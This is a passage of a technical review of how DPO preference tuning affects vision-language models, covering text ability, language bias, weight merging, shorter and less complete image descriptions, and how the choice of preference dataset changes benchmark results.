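| 1.5 billion | SFT | 34.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 |
| 1.5 billion | DPO | 46.8 | 56.9 | 57.3 |

DPO scored 12.1 points higher than SFT on MMLU, but the table has no scores from before this training stage, so DPO may have raised the score or SFT may have lowered it. Song and colleagues suggest that the preference data overlap with MMLU's subjects. Overlap alone does not explain the gap, since the models trained with SFT saw the same questions and chosen answers. The full dataset also lowered InternVL2's MMLU score under both methods.

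Damage from SFT seems more likely. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues increased from 0 to 80% the share of examples that were unusually long or contained special reasoning markers. The SFT model's average score over 16 visual benchmarks dropped from 62.2 to 53.2, while the DPO model's remained stable. They also found that DPO works best at much lower learning rates than SFT, which should keep the weights closer to their starting values.

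Small changes to the model can explain why DPO does little harm, but not why it improves on the starting model. When Li and colleagues tested different training settings, the lower learning rate barely changed LLaVA's score, and only the higher rate produced the large gain. The direction of the improvement must come from the contrast between better and worse answers.

### Chen and Li's measurement of language bias

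A text-only gain could have a cost if the model improves at predicting good answers from the text alone and makes less use of the image. *mDPO* (2024) had already warned that DPO can learn preferences that ignore the image, and proposed additional pairs in which only the image differs. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, set out to measure the effect during training. They calculated how much the log-probability of an answer y changed with the image v and without it, where x is now only the text of the prompt:

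$$R = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)}, \qquad B = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

R is the gain with the image and B the gain without it. Their difference, R − B, is the change in how much the image contributes to the answer's log-probability. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a log-probability of −60 with the image and −90 without it, so that the image adds 30. After training, the values are −50 and −78. Then R is 10, B is 12, and the image adds only 28. The answer has become more likely in both conditions, but more of its probability now comes from the text. (These numbers are invented.)

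During the visual instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and Li found that R and B rose almost together. When they then tuned the model on RLHF-V, a set of 5,700 human-annotated preference pairs, B rose faster than R for the chosen answers. A similar pattern appeared with VLFeedback, whose answers come from 12 models. In the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gain with the image exceeded the gain without it by a wider margin than in LLaVA, so the problem seems weaker in Qwen.

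Chen and Li trained these runs with DPO plus a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer. That term could raise both R and B, so plain DPO might produce different curves. They also read more into the visual instruction tuning curves than the measurement supports. Equal gains in R and B mean that the image's contribution has stayed the same, and a model that learns a new phrasing would be expected to show them, because phrasing is largely predictable from text. Only the DPO result, where B exceeds R, indicates a smaller contribution from the image.

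Their remedy for DPO is a penalty on the text-only probability:

$$L_{\text{LBP}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss falls when the model gives the answer a lower probability without the image than the reference model does. The model must then raise the answer's probability by relying on the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.07 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench before preference tuning, 2.42 after it and 2.91 with the penalty added. In descriptions of 100 photographs, three annotators found 155 errors for the untuned model, 137 after DPO and 83 with the penalty. Average description length stayed between 114 and 118, so the penalised model did not reduce its errors by writing less.

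DPO without the penalty led the model to invent fewer objects but make more errors in nearly every other category, such as colours, numbers and actions. Chen and Li take this as a sign that the model had copied the wording of the preferred answers without looking more closely at the image. The penalty helped Qwen2.5-VL-3B much less, raising its MMHal-Bench score from 2.98 to 3.07, still below the 3.28 it scored before either form of tuning.

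With one of their encoders, however, Song and colleagues found that DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on questions about charts and text in images and by 2.4 on other tests that depend heavily on vision. On tests that depend more on the language model's knowledge, its lead was often only a few tenths of a point. DPO also made the image encoder's features better for classifying photographs. These results don't directly contradict Chen and Li, because DPO can improve vision more than SFT does while improving text prediction even more.

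The training data may also account for some of the disagreement. For the 750,000 pairs without a known solution, Wang and colleagues made the rejected answer by cutting a response in half and having the model finish it without the image. Training on such pairs teaches a model to avoid what it would write from the text alone. RLHF-V does not build that contrast into its pairs.

The analysis supports the idea that DPO on image pairs changes how a model writes even when no image is present. It does not establish that the change is useful on ordinary text prompts, because B measures the probability of answers about missing images. Chen and Li evaluated the penalty on tasks with images. Since the penalty is designed to lower text-only probabilities, it could also remove the gains that Li and colleagues reported. Comparing MT-Bench scores with and without the penalty would test this directly.

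### Restoring text ability by merging weights

Ratzlaff and colleagues repaired text-only ability without preference data or further training. They calculated the difference between the weights of Mistral and those of the language model inside LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, and kept only its largest entries. They then moved LLaVA's weights a fraction α of the way back towards Mistral's. (The formula in the paper has the sign reversed, but the text scores approach Mistral's as α grows, so the merge must have gone towards Mistral.)

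With α = 0.1, the average over the eight text tests rose from 56.0 to 59.3, slightly above Mistral's 58.5. The merged model recovered most of what it had lost on HellaSwag and kept its gain on CommonsenseQA. For LLaVA-1.5, which had lost much less, the same α raised the GSM8K score only from 16.7 to 17.7, still below Vicuna's 20.1. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) also found that merging in a language-only model helped small multimodal models when their text scores began to decline.

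Larger merges destroyed visual ability. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral's accuracy on GQA fell from 55.1% to 14.1% at α = 0.5 and to nearly zero at α = 0.9. At α = 0.1, its GQA accuracy rose to 59.8% and its MMBench score rose from 40.6 to 62.9, but its scores on both parts of MME fell.

The visual improvements may come more from better-formatted answers than from better vision. Ratzlaff and colleagues measured an MMBench score of only 50.2 for the unmerged LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas Chen and Li list 64.9 for the same model. A gap that large suggests that the unmerged models lost marks in Ratzlaff and colleagues' test setup because of how they formatted their answers. A small merge raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score to 62.6, close to Chen and Li's figure for the unmerged model.

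Merging can restore only what the language model already had, while preference pairs can also teach new habits, such as ending with a clear final answer. The published scores do not show which method works better for text, because Ratzlaff and colleagues used only tests with fixed answers, and Li and colleagues used only judged tests of conversation and instruction following. Running MT-Bench on a merged LLaVA-1.5, and MMLU and GSM8K on the DPO-tuned one, would allow a direct comparison.

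## Shorter and less detailed descriptions

A vision-language model can lower its hallucination score by recognising objects more accurately or by naming fewer of them. Preference tuning often leads to both, so the user gets a more reliable description that leaves out things plainly visible in the picture. This side effect varies widely in size between models and datasets, and in some experiments tuning made descriptions more complete instead.

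### Why saying less lowers the score

Shorter descriptions can lower AMBER's share of responses with any hallucination even if the model is no more accurate per object. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting each object it mentions wrong, independently of the others. A description with ten objects then has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one error, while a description with four objects has a 19% chance.

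The hallucinated-object share would stay at 5% in this example, but in practice it also falls when descriptions end sooner, because objects mentioned later are more likely to be hallucinated. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) raised the limit on how many tokens LLaVA-1.5-7B could write and found that its error scores rose with the limit. They attribute this to the model's own text making up a growing part of its input, which leaves the image with less influence on each new word.

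Training a model just to stop sooner can improve its hallucination score. *mDPO* reports AMBER results for one such method, called EOS after the end-of-sequence marker. EOS cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of hallucinating responses from 36.4% to 22.7%, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 49.1%.

The loss of detail can be much larger. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports that, on the same model, a method called VISTA reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 48.2% to 16.0%. However, the F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the named objects with the share of real objects named, fell from 73.8 to 65.7. Since the named objects had become more accurate, F1 must have fallen because the captions left out more real objects. Another method in the comparison, Devils, reduced the share of captions with an invented object to 31.8% and raised F1 to 79.9, so the trade-off is not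 inevitable.

### How the DPO loss can teach brevity

DPO compares the changes in two answers' log-probabilities, and each log-probability is a sum over tokens. If the chosen answer has 60 tokens, the rejected answer has 100, and training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1, the chosen answer's total falls by 6 and the rejected answer's by 10. The gap between the two changes is then −6 − (−10) = 4, and with β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.513. The loss drops even though the model has learned nothing about the image and the chosen answer has become less likely (likelihood displacement).

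A greater readiness to stop produces this kind of fall. At each position, the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, and one of those tokens is the marker that ends the answer. If the end marker becomes more probable everywhere, the other tokens become less probable. A 100-token answer passes up about 100 chances to stop and a 60-token answer only about 60, so the longer one loses more. (The marker at the very end becomes more likely in both answers, which roughly cancels out.)

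A small increase in the probability of stopping can shorten many sampled answers. An extra 1% chance of stopping at each position lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, but it would cut short 63% of the sampled answers that would otherwise have reached 100 tokens. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, answers stay the same until the end marker becomes the most probable token.

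The direction reverses if the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 60. A uniform fall of 0.1 per token raises the loss to 0.913, and a uniform rise of the same size lowers it to 0.513. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the model less likely to stop, so its answers tend to get longer.

In a large dataset, the rejected answer can be longer in some pairs and the chosen answer longer in others. In Wang and colleagues' pairs with a known solution, rejected answers are on average about 50 tokens longer, so a fall of 0.1 in log-probability per token would add 5 to the DPO gap. In their other pairs, chosen answers are about 40 tokens longer, so the same fall would subtract 4. The first group is more than three times as large, so on balance the data favour shorter answers, although the SFT term in the loss works against a general fall in the chosen answers' probability.

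Cutting answers to a common length can limit such gaps. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) compared DPO on full answers with DPO on answers cut to 90 tokens. On ChartQA, a test of questions about charts, accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 83.0% before DPO, 80.6% after DPO on full answers and 84.2% after DPO on cut answers. This shows that the number of tokens in the loss matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the length gap, because cutting also removes anything the model would have learned from the later tokens.

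For models that handle only text, researchers have mostly worried about the opposite problem. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO made answers 10% to 40% longer. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) counters this growth with an extra term inside the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_w - \Delta_l\right] + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)\right)$$

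Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and α is a positive weight. If the chosen answer is longer, the extra term already lowers the loss, so training does less to widen the gap in log-probability. With hallucination data whose chosen answers are shorter, the same term would do harm by strengthening the training on those pairs.

Preference tuning can lengthen answers about images too. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) applied DPO to a model that both interprets and generates images, and its average answer grew from 32.7 to 34.9 words. Across the training methods in that study, the correlation between average answer length and the score for visual questions was 0.97. The score counts relevant content, so longer answers tend to score higher, and some of the apparent improvement in understanding comes from extra text.

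DPO can also pick up superficial differences other than length. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced HA-DPO, in which GPT-4 corrects a model's descriptions and the corrected version becomes the chosen answer. At first the two answers in a pair also differed in style, because GPT-4 had written only one of them. Training on these pairs eventually made the model repeat the same word or sentence. The problem disappeared when GPT-4 rewrote both answers.

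### Coverage and hallucination on AMBER

Qiu and colleagues compiled AMBER results for several tuning methods. Their main comparison is between DPO and their own method, DA-DPO, which restrains the model more strongly on pairs whose answers are easy to tell apart. For both rows below, the models were trained on BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers were generated from weakened images or had errors inserted. The other three methods used different data, so the table does not compare loss functions on equal terms.

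| Model | Preference tuning | Coverage (%) | Responses with a hallucination (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 51.0 | 36.4 |
| | HA-DPO | 33.6 (doubtful) | 19.7 (doubtful) |
| | CLIP-DPO | 47.8 | 16.6 |
| | mDPO | 52.4 | 24.5 |
| | DPO | 58.4 | 35.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 57.4 | 28.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| | DPO | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 59.0 | 32.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 74.8 | 70.4 |
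| | DPO | 66.5 | 59.0 |
| | DA-DPO | 64.1 | 51.8 |

These two figures for HA-DPO, which seem to show it losing a third of its coverage, are probably wrong. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the method on POPE, MME and their own sentence-level test, so the AMBER results come from later studies. *mDPO* and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* both list a coverage of 49.8% and a hallucination rate of 30.9%. Fu and colleagues measured 49.7% and 29.9% in their own evaluation. The smaller change also fits the sentence-level test, in which the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentences with a hallucination fell only from 36.7% to 34.0%. HA-DPO is therefore better evidence for a small loss of coverage than for a large one.

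DPO had the opposite effect on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which named more objects and so had more chances to make a mistake. Coverage rose by 9.5 points and the share of responses with hallucinations rose by 11.8 points, although the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.6%. The extra objects do not seem to explain the whole increase in responses with hallucinations, so the errors were probably also spread over more responses.

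By contrast, LLaVA-OneVision-7B named fewer objects after DPO on the same dataset, and its share of hallucinating responses fell by 11.4 points. Its share of hallucinated objects fell only from 8.4% to 7.7%. The accuracy of the named objects improved by less than one point in both this model and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, although DPO would appear to have helped the first and harmed the second if judged only by the share of hallucinating responses.

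One possible reason for the difference is that training moves every model towards the chosen answers' level of detail, which may be higher than LLaVA-1.5's and lower than OneVision's. Qiu and colleagues also trained the models differently, updating all of OneVision's weights but using LoRA for LLaVA-1.5. A similar pattern appears in *mDPO*, whose loss kept LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage near its starting value but lowered that of Bunny-3B, a smaller vision-language model, from 75.6% to 67.4%. Two models are a small sample, but they suggest that experiments on LLaVA-1.5, which starts with a coverage of only about 51%, may underestimate how much detail a more thorough model can lose.

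Coverage also depends on the choice of preference data. With ordinary DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qiu and colleagues measured coverage of 58.4% after training on BPO, 55.1% on VLFeedback and 50.8% on human preferences from the LLaVA-RLHF project. In all five of their direct comparisons, DA-DPO had lower coverage than DPO, by 0.1 to 2.9 points, and fewer responses containing hallucinations.

The strength of β shifts the balance too. CHAIR-DPO, the method from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, gave these results on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

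| β | Coverage (%) | Responses with a hallucination (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned model | 51.7 | 35.0 |
| 0.5 | 48.7 | 18.4 |
| 0.3 | 47.4 | 16.2 |
| 0.2 | 46.6 | 14.7 |

Most of the improvement was already present at β = 0.5, where coverage had fallen by 3.0 points. Lowering β to 0.2 reduced the share of responses with hallucinations by another 3.7 points and coverage by another 2.1 points, a noticeably smaller reduction in hallucination for each point of coverage lost.

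### Fewer objects in nearly as many words

Descriptions can cover less of an image even if they stay long. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared four publicly released models built from LLaVA-1.5-7B: HA-DPO, CHAIR-DPO, RLAIF-V and CSR. RLAIF-V learns from the feedback of openly available AI models, and CSR learns from scores for its own answers. Each model described 500 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with 80 labelled kinds of object. Recall in the table is the share of the labelled kinds that the descriptions mention.

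| Model | Words per description | Kinds of object named | Recall (%) | Object mentions that are wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned LLaVA | 89.7 | 3.2 | 80.5 | 14.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 93.4 | 2.2 | 68.4 | 3.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77.6 | 2.1 | 65.1 | 3.9 |
| CSR | 75.1 | 2.2 | 66.0 | 5.5 |
| HA-DPO | 83.5 | 2.8 | 76.2 | 12.1 |

RLAIF-V's descriptions had 4% more words than the untuned model's but named about a third fewer kinds of object, a loss of detail that word counts alone would not show. CSR's descriptions shortened the most, by 16%, but its recall was slightly higher than CHAIR-DPO's.

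Some of the objects that the tuned models left out were in the photographs. Counting each kind of object once per description, 26.4% of the kinds that the untuned model named were absent from the photograph, compared with 7.4% for RLAIF-V. The average number of correct kinds per description fell from about 2.4 to 2.0, and the number of wrong kinds fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. Roughly a third of the kinds that RLAIF-V stopped mentioning were in the photograph. The same calculation gives about 40% for CHAIR-DPO and CSR.

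Lee then tested how much of the improvement the untuned model could achieve just by stopping sooner. He added a constant to the end marker's score at every step and raised it until the untuned model's recall matched a tuned model's. When the untuned model matched RLAIF-V's recall, its share of wrong mentions had fallen from 14.4% to about 7.7%. Early stopping reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On a second set of 500 photographs, the figures were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO's improvement was too small to give a useful percentage, and the HA-DPO model had no measurable advantage over the untuned model at equal recall.

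A model could therefore achieve most of the measured reduction in hallucination, but not all of it, without perceiving images any better. At equal recall, RLAIF-V still had 4.3 to 5.0 points fewer wrong mentions than the untuned model, depending on the photographs used, and CHAIR-DPO had 2.4 to 4.6 points fewer. CSR's advantage of 1.3 to 2.5 points is less certain. On AMBER, early stopping explained only 20% of RLAIF-V's improvement, because the model's coverage there had fallen by just 1.8 points.

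However, the tuned models did not simply stop sooner. At equal recall, their descriptions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the early-stopping model's. When Lee matched the descriptions by length instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of the improvement. The usual correction for length would therefore have made the tuned models look far better than matching by recall did.

He also made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more by lowering the end marker's score. This recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall, and about 95% of the added object mentions repeated objects already named in the description. In one example, CHAIR-DPO's description grew from 82 to 132 words without naming any new kind of object. The untuned model's description of the same photograph named about half of the objects that the tuned models missed.

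The token-sum mechanism cannot fully explain these results. If tuning had only made the end marker more likely, lowering its score should have brought the missing objects back. Tuning must also have changed which objects the models mention, probably by making them avoid the kinds of objects that often appeared in rejected answers.

### When users ask for longer answers

Fu and colleagues tested a more natural way of getting a longer description by adding the instruction "answer in 800 words" to AMBER's description task. The training data for their own method, HDPO, includes pairs in which the chosen answer is an accurate caption of more than 300 tokens and the rejected answer becomes less faithful to the image towards the end. SeVa uses answers to distorted images as its rejected examples.

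| Model | Coverage, normal prompt | Coverage, 800 words requested | Hallucinating responses, normal prompt | Hallucinating responses, 800 words requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 | 54.4 | 35.1 | 45.1 |
| HA-DPO | 49.7 | 52.9 | 29.9 | 37.6 |
| SeVa | 53.4 | 57.8 | 35.6 | 43.4 |
| BPO | 58.8 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 55.3 |
| HDPO | 50.2 | 54.7 | 15.8 | 21.4 |

All five models named more objects when asked to, but more of their responses contained errors. Results from the normal prompt alone can be misleading. With that prompt, BPO hallucinated in a slightly smaller share of its responses than the untuned model did, but with the longer request its share was 10 percentage points higher than the untuned model's.

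In the table, HDPO and the untuned model have almost identical coverage when asked for 800 words (54.7% and 54.4%), but HDPO hallucinated in less than half as many responses, a difference that shorter or less detailed descriptions cannot explain. The result also shows that a tuned model can recover coverage when a user asks for detail, which seems to conflict with Lee's result. But HDPO was trained on long, accurate captions, and an instruction can change what a model describes, whereas lowering the end marker's score only delays the end of the description. Testing Lee's four models with the 800-word request would show which of these differences matters.

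### Methods that try to keep the detail

Some of the omissions come from how developers choose the better answer. CHAIR-DPO ranks two answers only by the share of the objects they mention that are hallucinated. For a photograph with ten objects, it would rank an answer that names only one real object above an answer that names nine real objects and one absent one. Ranking by F1 would reverse that order, since the first answer scores 18% and the second 90%.

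Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, added completeness as a criterion for selecting preference pairs. They had two language models check 8,386 existing pairs, and the instructions required the chosen answer to keep the essential correct content as well as remove the hallucination. If both models rejected a pair, LLaVA tried to repair the chosen answer. They then tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had a coverage of 51.7% and a hallucination rate of 35.9% before tuning.

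Ordinary DPO on the unchecked pairs gave 49.9% and 25.2%. Of the two versions with checked pairs and a modified loss, the first gave 49.6% and 25.5%, and the second gave 50.4% and 26.9%. The check made little difference to coverage, but it was also mild, because the judges accepted 93% of the original pairs in one version and 85% in the other. Alqahtani and colleagues ran each version once and caution that average scores cannot show whether reducing hallucinations caused the loss of coverage.

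Other methods have improved both measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which presents preference pairs in order from easy to hard, reports 58.2% coverage, with hallucinations in 30.6% of responses. MFPO, which like mDPO adds preferences between images, reached 55.7% and 22.5%. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) raised coverage from 49.4% to 53.3% without preference tuning, and reduced the share of responses with hallucinations from 36.7% to 23.2%. Hallucinations can therefore be reduced without making descriptions less complete, at least in a model whose coverage starts as low as LLaVA-1.5's.

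Lee proposes adding the missing objects back to the descriptions after tuning. His method has both the untuned and the tuned model describe the image, and lists the objects that only the untuned model names. For each of these objects that the untuned model generated with high confidence, it adds a sentence to the tuned model's description, such as "There is also a handbag in the image." The confidence threshold comes from a separate set of photographs. The method does not check the added objects against the image.

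On new photographs, this method brought the recall of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to within one point of the untuned model's. Their share of wrong objects, with each kind counted once, was still 5.2, 1.9 and 1.1 points lower. The method recovers detail but loses much of the reduction in hallucination, and it needs two descriptions of every image. For CSR, Lee found no advantage over the much simpler option of stopping the untuned model slightly early.

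## How the preference data shape the side effects

On LLaVA-1.5, DPO raised coverage with one preference dataset and left it unchanged with another, so some side effects must come from the preference pairs. In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues at Apple tested this by applying DPO to LLaVA-1.6-7B with each of three public datasets. All three reduced hallucination in answers to open questions, but one made the model's answers less helpful and less complete, another made them more helpful but worsened its yes-or-no answers about objects, and the third made its descriptions more complete. The datasets differ in size and in how their makers produced the better and worse answers.

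### Corrections, rankings and inserted errors

People built the RLHF-V dataset by correcting a model's mistakes by hand, with the corrected answer as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-V* that two independently written answers differ in superficial habits and random wording as well as quality, while a correction changes only the quality. Their first release had 1,400 prompts with answers from Muffin, a 2023 vision-language model. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, most often to objects, positions and numbers. The Apple team used a later release with 5,700 pairs and more varied sources.

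*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) collected 82,400 instructions and had at least four models from a pool of 12 answer each one. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. In each pair, the answer with the higher average rating became the chosen one. GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 76% of 200 comparisons, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. It also rated its own answers highest, at 4.70 on average against 3.95 for the next model. It may well have been the best model in the pool, but its high ratings mean that the data also favour its way of writing.

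*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents POVID, which takes 17,000 examples from LLaVA's visual instruction data and keeps the original answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V wrote the rejected answers by inserting plausible errors into these correct answers, such as giving two men in a boat fishing poles that are not in the picture. Because the chosen answers come from LLaVA's own training data, they contain little that is new to the model.

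### A hallucination judge that could not see the images

Amirloo and colleagues measured hallucination in open answers with MMHal-Bench, but found a flaw in its scoring. The judge is a text-only GPT-4, which compares each answer with a reference answer and a short list of objects in the picture. It may mark a correct detail as a hallucination if neither source mentions it. When asked how many people were in a picture, one tuned model answered four: a man, a woman and two children. The reference answer gave only the number, and the judge marked the response as a hallucination. The judge also missed real errors, such as a description of a backpack's side view, which the picture did not show. When the researchers checked 96 cases by hand, they disagreed with the score in 21.

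Their corrected version keeps the questions and scoring instructions but has GPT-4o judge the answers with the image in view. They compared it with human judgements and found that it reflected real hallucinations better. Yu and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on this benchmark, and had people count them instead.

The flaw can distort measurements of side effects. It penalises correct detail, so a model can gain points by saying less, and it can also hide an improvement. After DPO on VLFeedback, LLaVA-1.6's score under MMHal-Bench's original scoring was almost unchanged (2.95 before, 2.96 after), while its image-checked score rose from 2.75 to 2.99.

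POPE has labelling problems too. The team checked 100 answers that were scored as wrong and found that about 20 had incorrect or disputable labels. This may help explain why most of their models scored between 86 and 88 on POPE, regardless of their results on other tests.

### Three datasets on LLaVA-1.6-7B

The table shows the results with the full datasets and with 5,000 pairs from each. The team measured coverage on descriptions of COCO photographs.

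| Preference data | Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench, image-checked | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | GQA | Coverage (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 64.23 | 68.13 |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 62.89 | 64.26 |
| VLFeedback | 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 62.54 | 66.67 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 64.12 | 73.48 |
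| RLHF-V | 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 39.72 | 63.35 | 64.68 |
| VLFeedback | 5,000 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 64.09 | 68.03 |
| POVID | 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 64.34 | 71.80 |

At full size, RLHF-V reduced hallucination in open answers the most but had the worst side effects, lowering LLaVA-Bench by 10.3 points, MM-Vet by 6.8 and coverage by 3.9. VLFeedback raised LLaVA-Bench by 9.7 points, above the untuned 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 (88.35), but lowered POPE by 4.6. POVID raised POPE and coverage but lowered MM-Vet by 3.3.

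Cutting the datasets to 5,000 pairs reduced or removed several of these effects. VLFeedback's loss on POPE disappeared, and its gain on LLaVA-Bench shrank to 2.3 points. POVID's loss on MM-Vet shrank to 0.6 points, while about two thirds of its coverage gain and all of its POPE gain remained. RLHF-V's losses remained, but the cut removed only about an eighth of its pairs. The 5,000 RLHF-V pairs changed the LLaVA-Bench score by 8.8 points, far more than 5,000 pairs from either of the other datasets. Dataset size therefore explains much of VLFeedback's effects, but not the difference between RLHF-V and the other two datasets.

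Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the datasets lack the specialised knowledge that MM-Vet tests, and that a smaller dataset leaves the model closer to its starting point. VLFeedback, with its varied prompts, may contain some of that knowledge. A lack of specialised knowledge could explain why preference tuning did not improve MM-Vet scores, but it explains less fully why RLHF-V lowered them so much.

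Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The paper lists the untuned model's LLaVA-Bench score as 80.85 in most tables but as 78.96 in another, so a difference of two points may mean nothing. Dropping 700 of the RLHF-V pairs raised MM-Vet by 2.6 points, which is also hard to attribute to the data. The team also searched over learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of passes and values of β from 0.05 to 0.5, and reported the best result for each method. Because the eight scores moved in different directions, choosing the best run was partly a matter of judgement.

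### The same datasets on weaker and stronger models

Two other studies tuned different models on the same data. Zhou and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and the much stronger Qwen2-VL-7B in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*. The table gives the change in each score after DPO.

| Starting model | Study | MM-Vet, RLHF-V | MM-Vet, VLFeedback | POPE, RLHF-V | POPE, VLFeedback |
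| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Zhou and colleagues | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −2.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wang, Liao and colleagues | +0.4 | +3.6 | −0.2 | −10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Amirloo and colleagues | −6.8 | −0.1 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Wang, Liao and colleagues | −2.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −1.5 |

Tuning on VLFeedback lowered POPE scores in all four comparisons, so this is one of the better-supported side effects. Tuning on RLHF-V lowered MM-Vet scores only for the two stronger models. RLHF-V's chosen answers are corrected versions of older models' answers, and they may be at least as good as LLaVA-1.5's own answers but worse than those of LLaVA-1.6 or Qwen2-VL. If so, experiments on LLaVA-1.5 may understate losses of general skills as well as losses of detail.

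Results on LLaVA-Bench are less consistent. In Zhou and colleagues' results, RLHF-V raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 63.4 to 65.4 and left Qwen2-VL's at 76.6, so the ten-point loss on LLaVA-1.6 did not recur. VLFeedback raised Qwen2-VL's score from 76.6 to 81.4 but lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 63.4 to 62.1. The 62.1 is doubtful because the VLFeedback model's scores on four general benchmarks match those of the untuned LLaVA-1.5 in another table of the same paper, so the two rows may have been mixed up.

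Li, Xie and colleagues also compared RLHF-V with VLFeedback at equal size, training Qwen-VL-Chat on 1,400 pairs from each. RLHF-V improved MMHal-Bench but lowered MM-Vet and the reasoning part of MME. VLFeedback raised MM-Vet and the perception part of MME. The researchers attribute the difference to RLHF-V's narrow range of tasks. The comparison is less clear because they paired the best and worst answers to each VLFeedback prompt, which gives a stronger contrast than ordinary pairs. In a separate experiment, training on a fifth of VLFeedback gave an MM-Vet score of 45.1, slightly below the untuned model's 45.7, while training on the full dataset raised it to 49.9.

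### Chosen answers, rejected answers and unwanted cues

Amirloo and colleagues then varied one part of the pairs at a time, again with 5,000 pairs. They kept VLFeedback's chosen answers but had GPT-4 make the rejected ones by inserting errors. The image-checked MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.00 to 3.33 and LLaVA-Bench from 83.1 to 86.7, but MM-Vet fell from 43.2 to 38.0. When they also took the prompts only from LLaVA's earlier training data, MM-Vet recovered to 41.5 and coverage rose to 70.4%, but the MMHal-Bench score fell to 2.96. Good results therefore did not require new prompts, which may have contributed to the loss on MM-Vet.

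Using a stronger model to write the chosen answers did not help either. With LLaVA's prompts and inserted errors, the team compared chosen answers written by GPT-4V with ones written by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained. Training on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers led to slightly higher scores on LLaVA-Bench (88.6 against 86.8) and MM-Vet (42.2 against 40.1), so a high LLaVA-Bench score does not depend on copying GPT-4V. However, the LLaVA-1.5-7B answers had been selected for quality, since GPT-4V had ranked each of them above other models' answers to the same prompt.

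The inserted errors had to be realistic. Training worked less well when a weaker language model wrote them, or when the rejected answers contained an obvious label marking them as wrong. A model can tell the preferred answer from the rejected one in such pairs without using the image.

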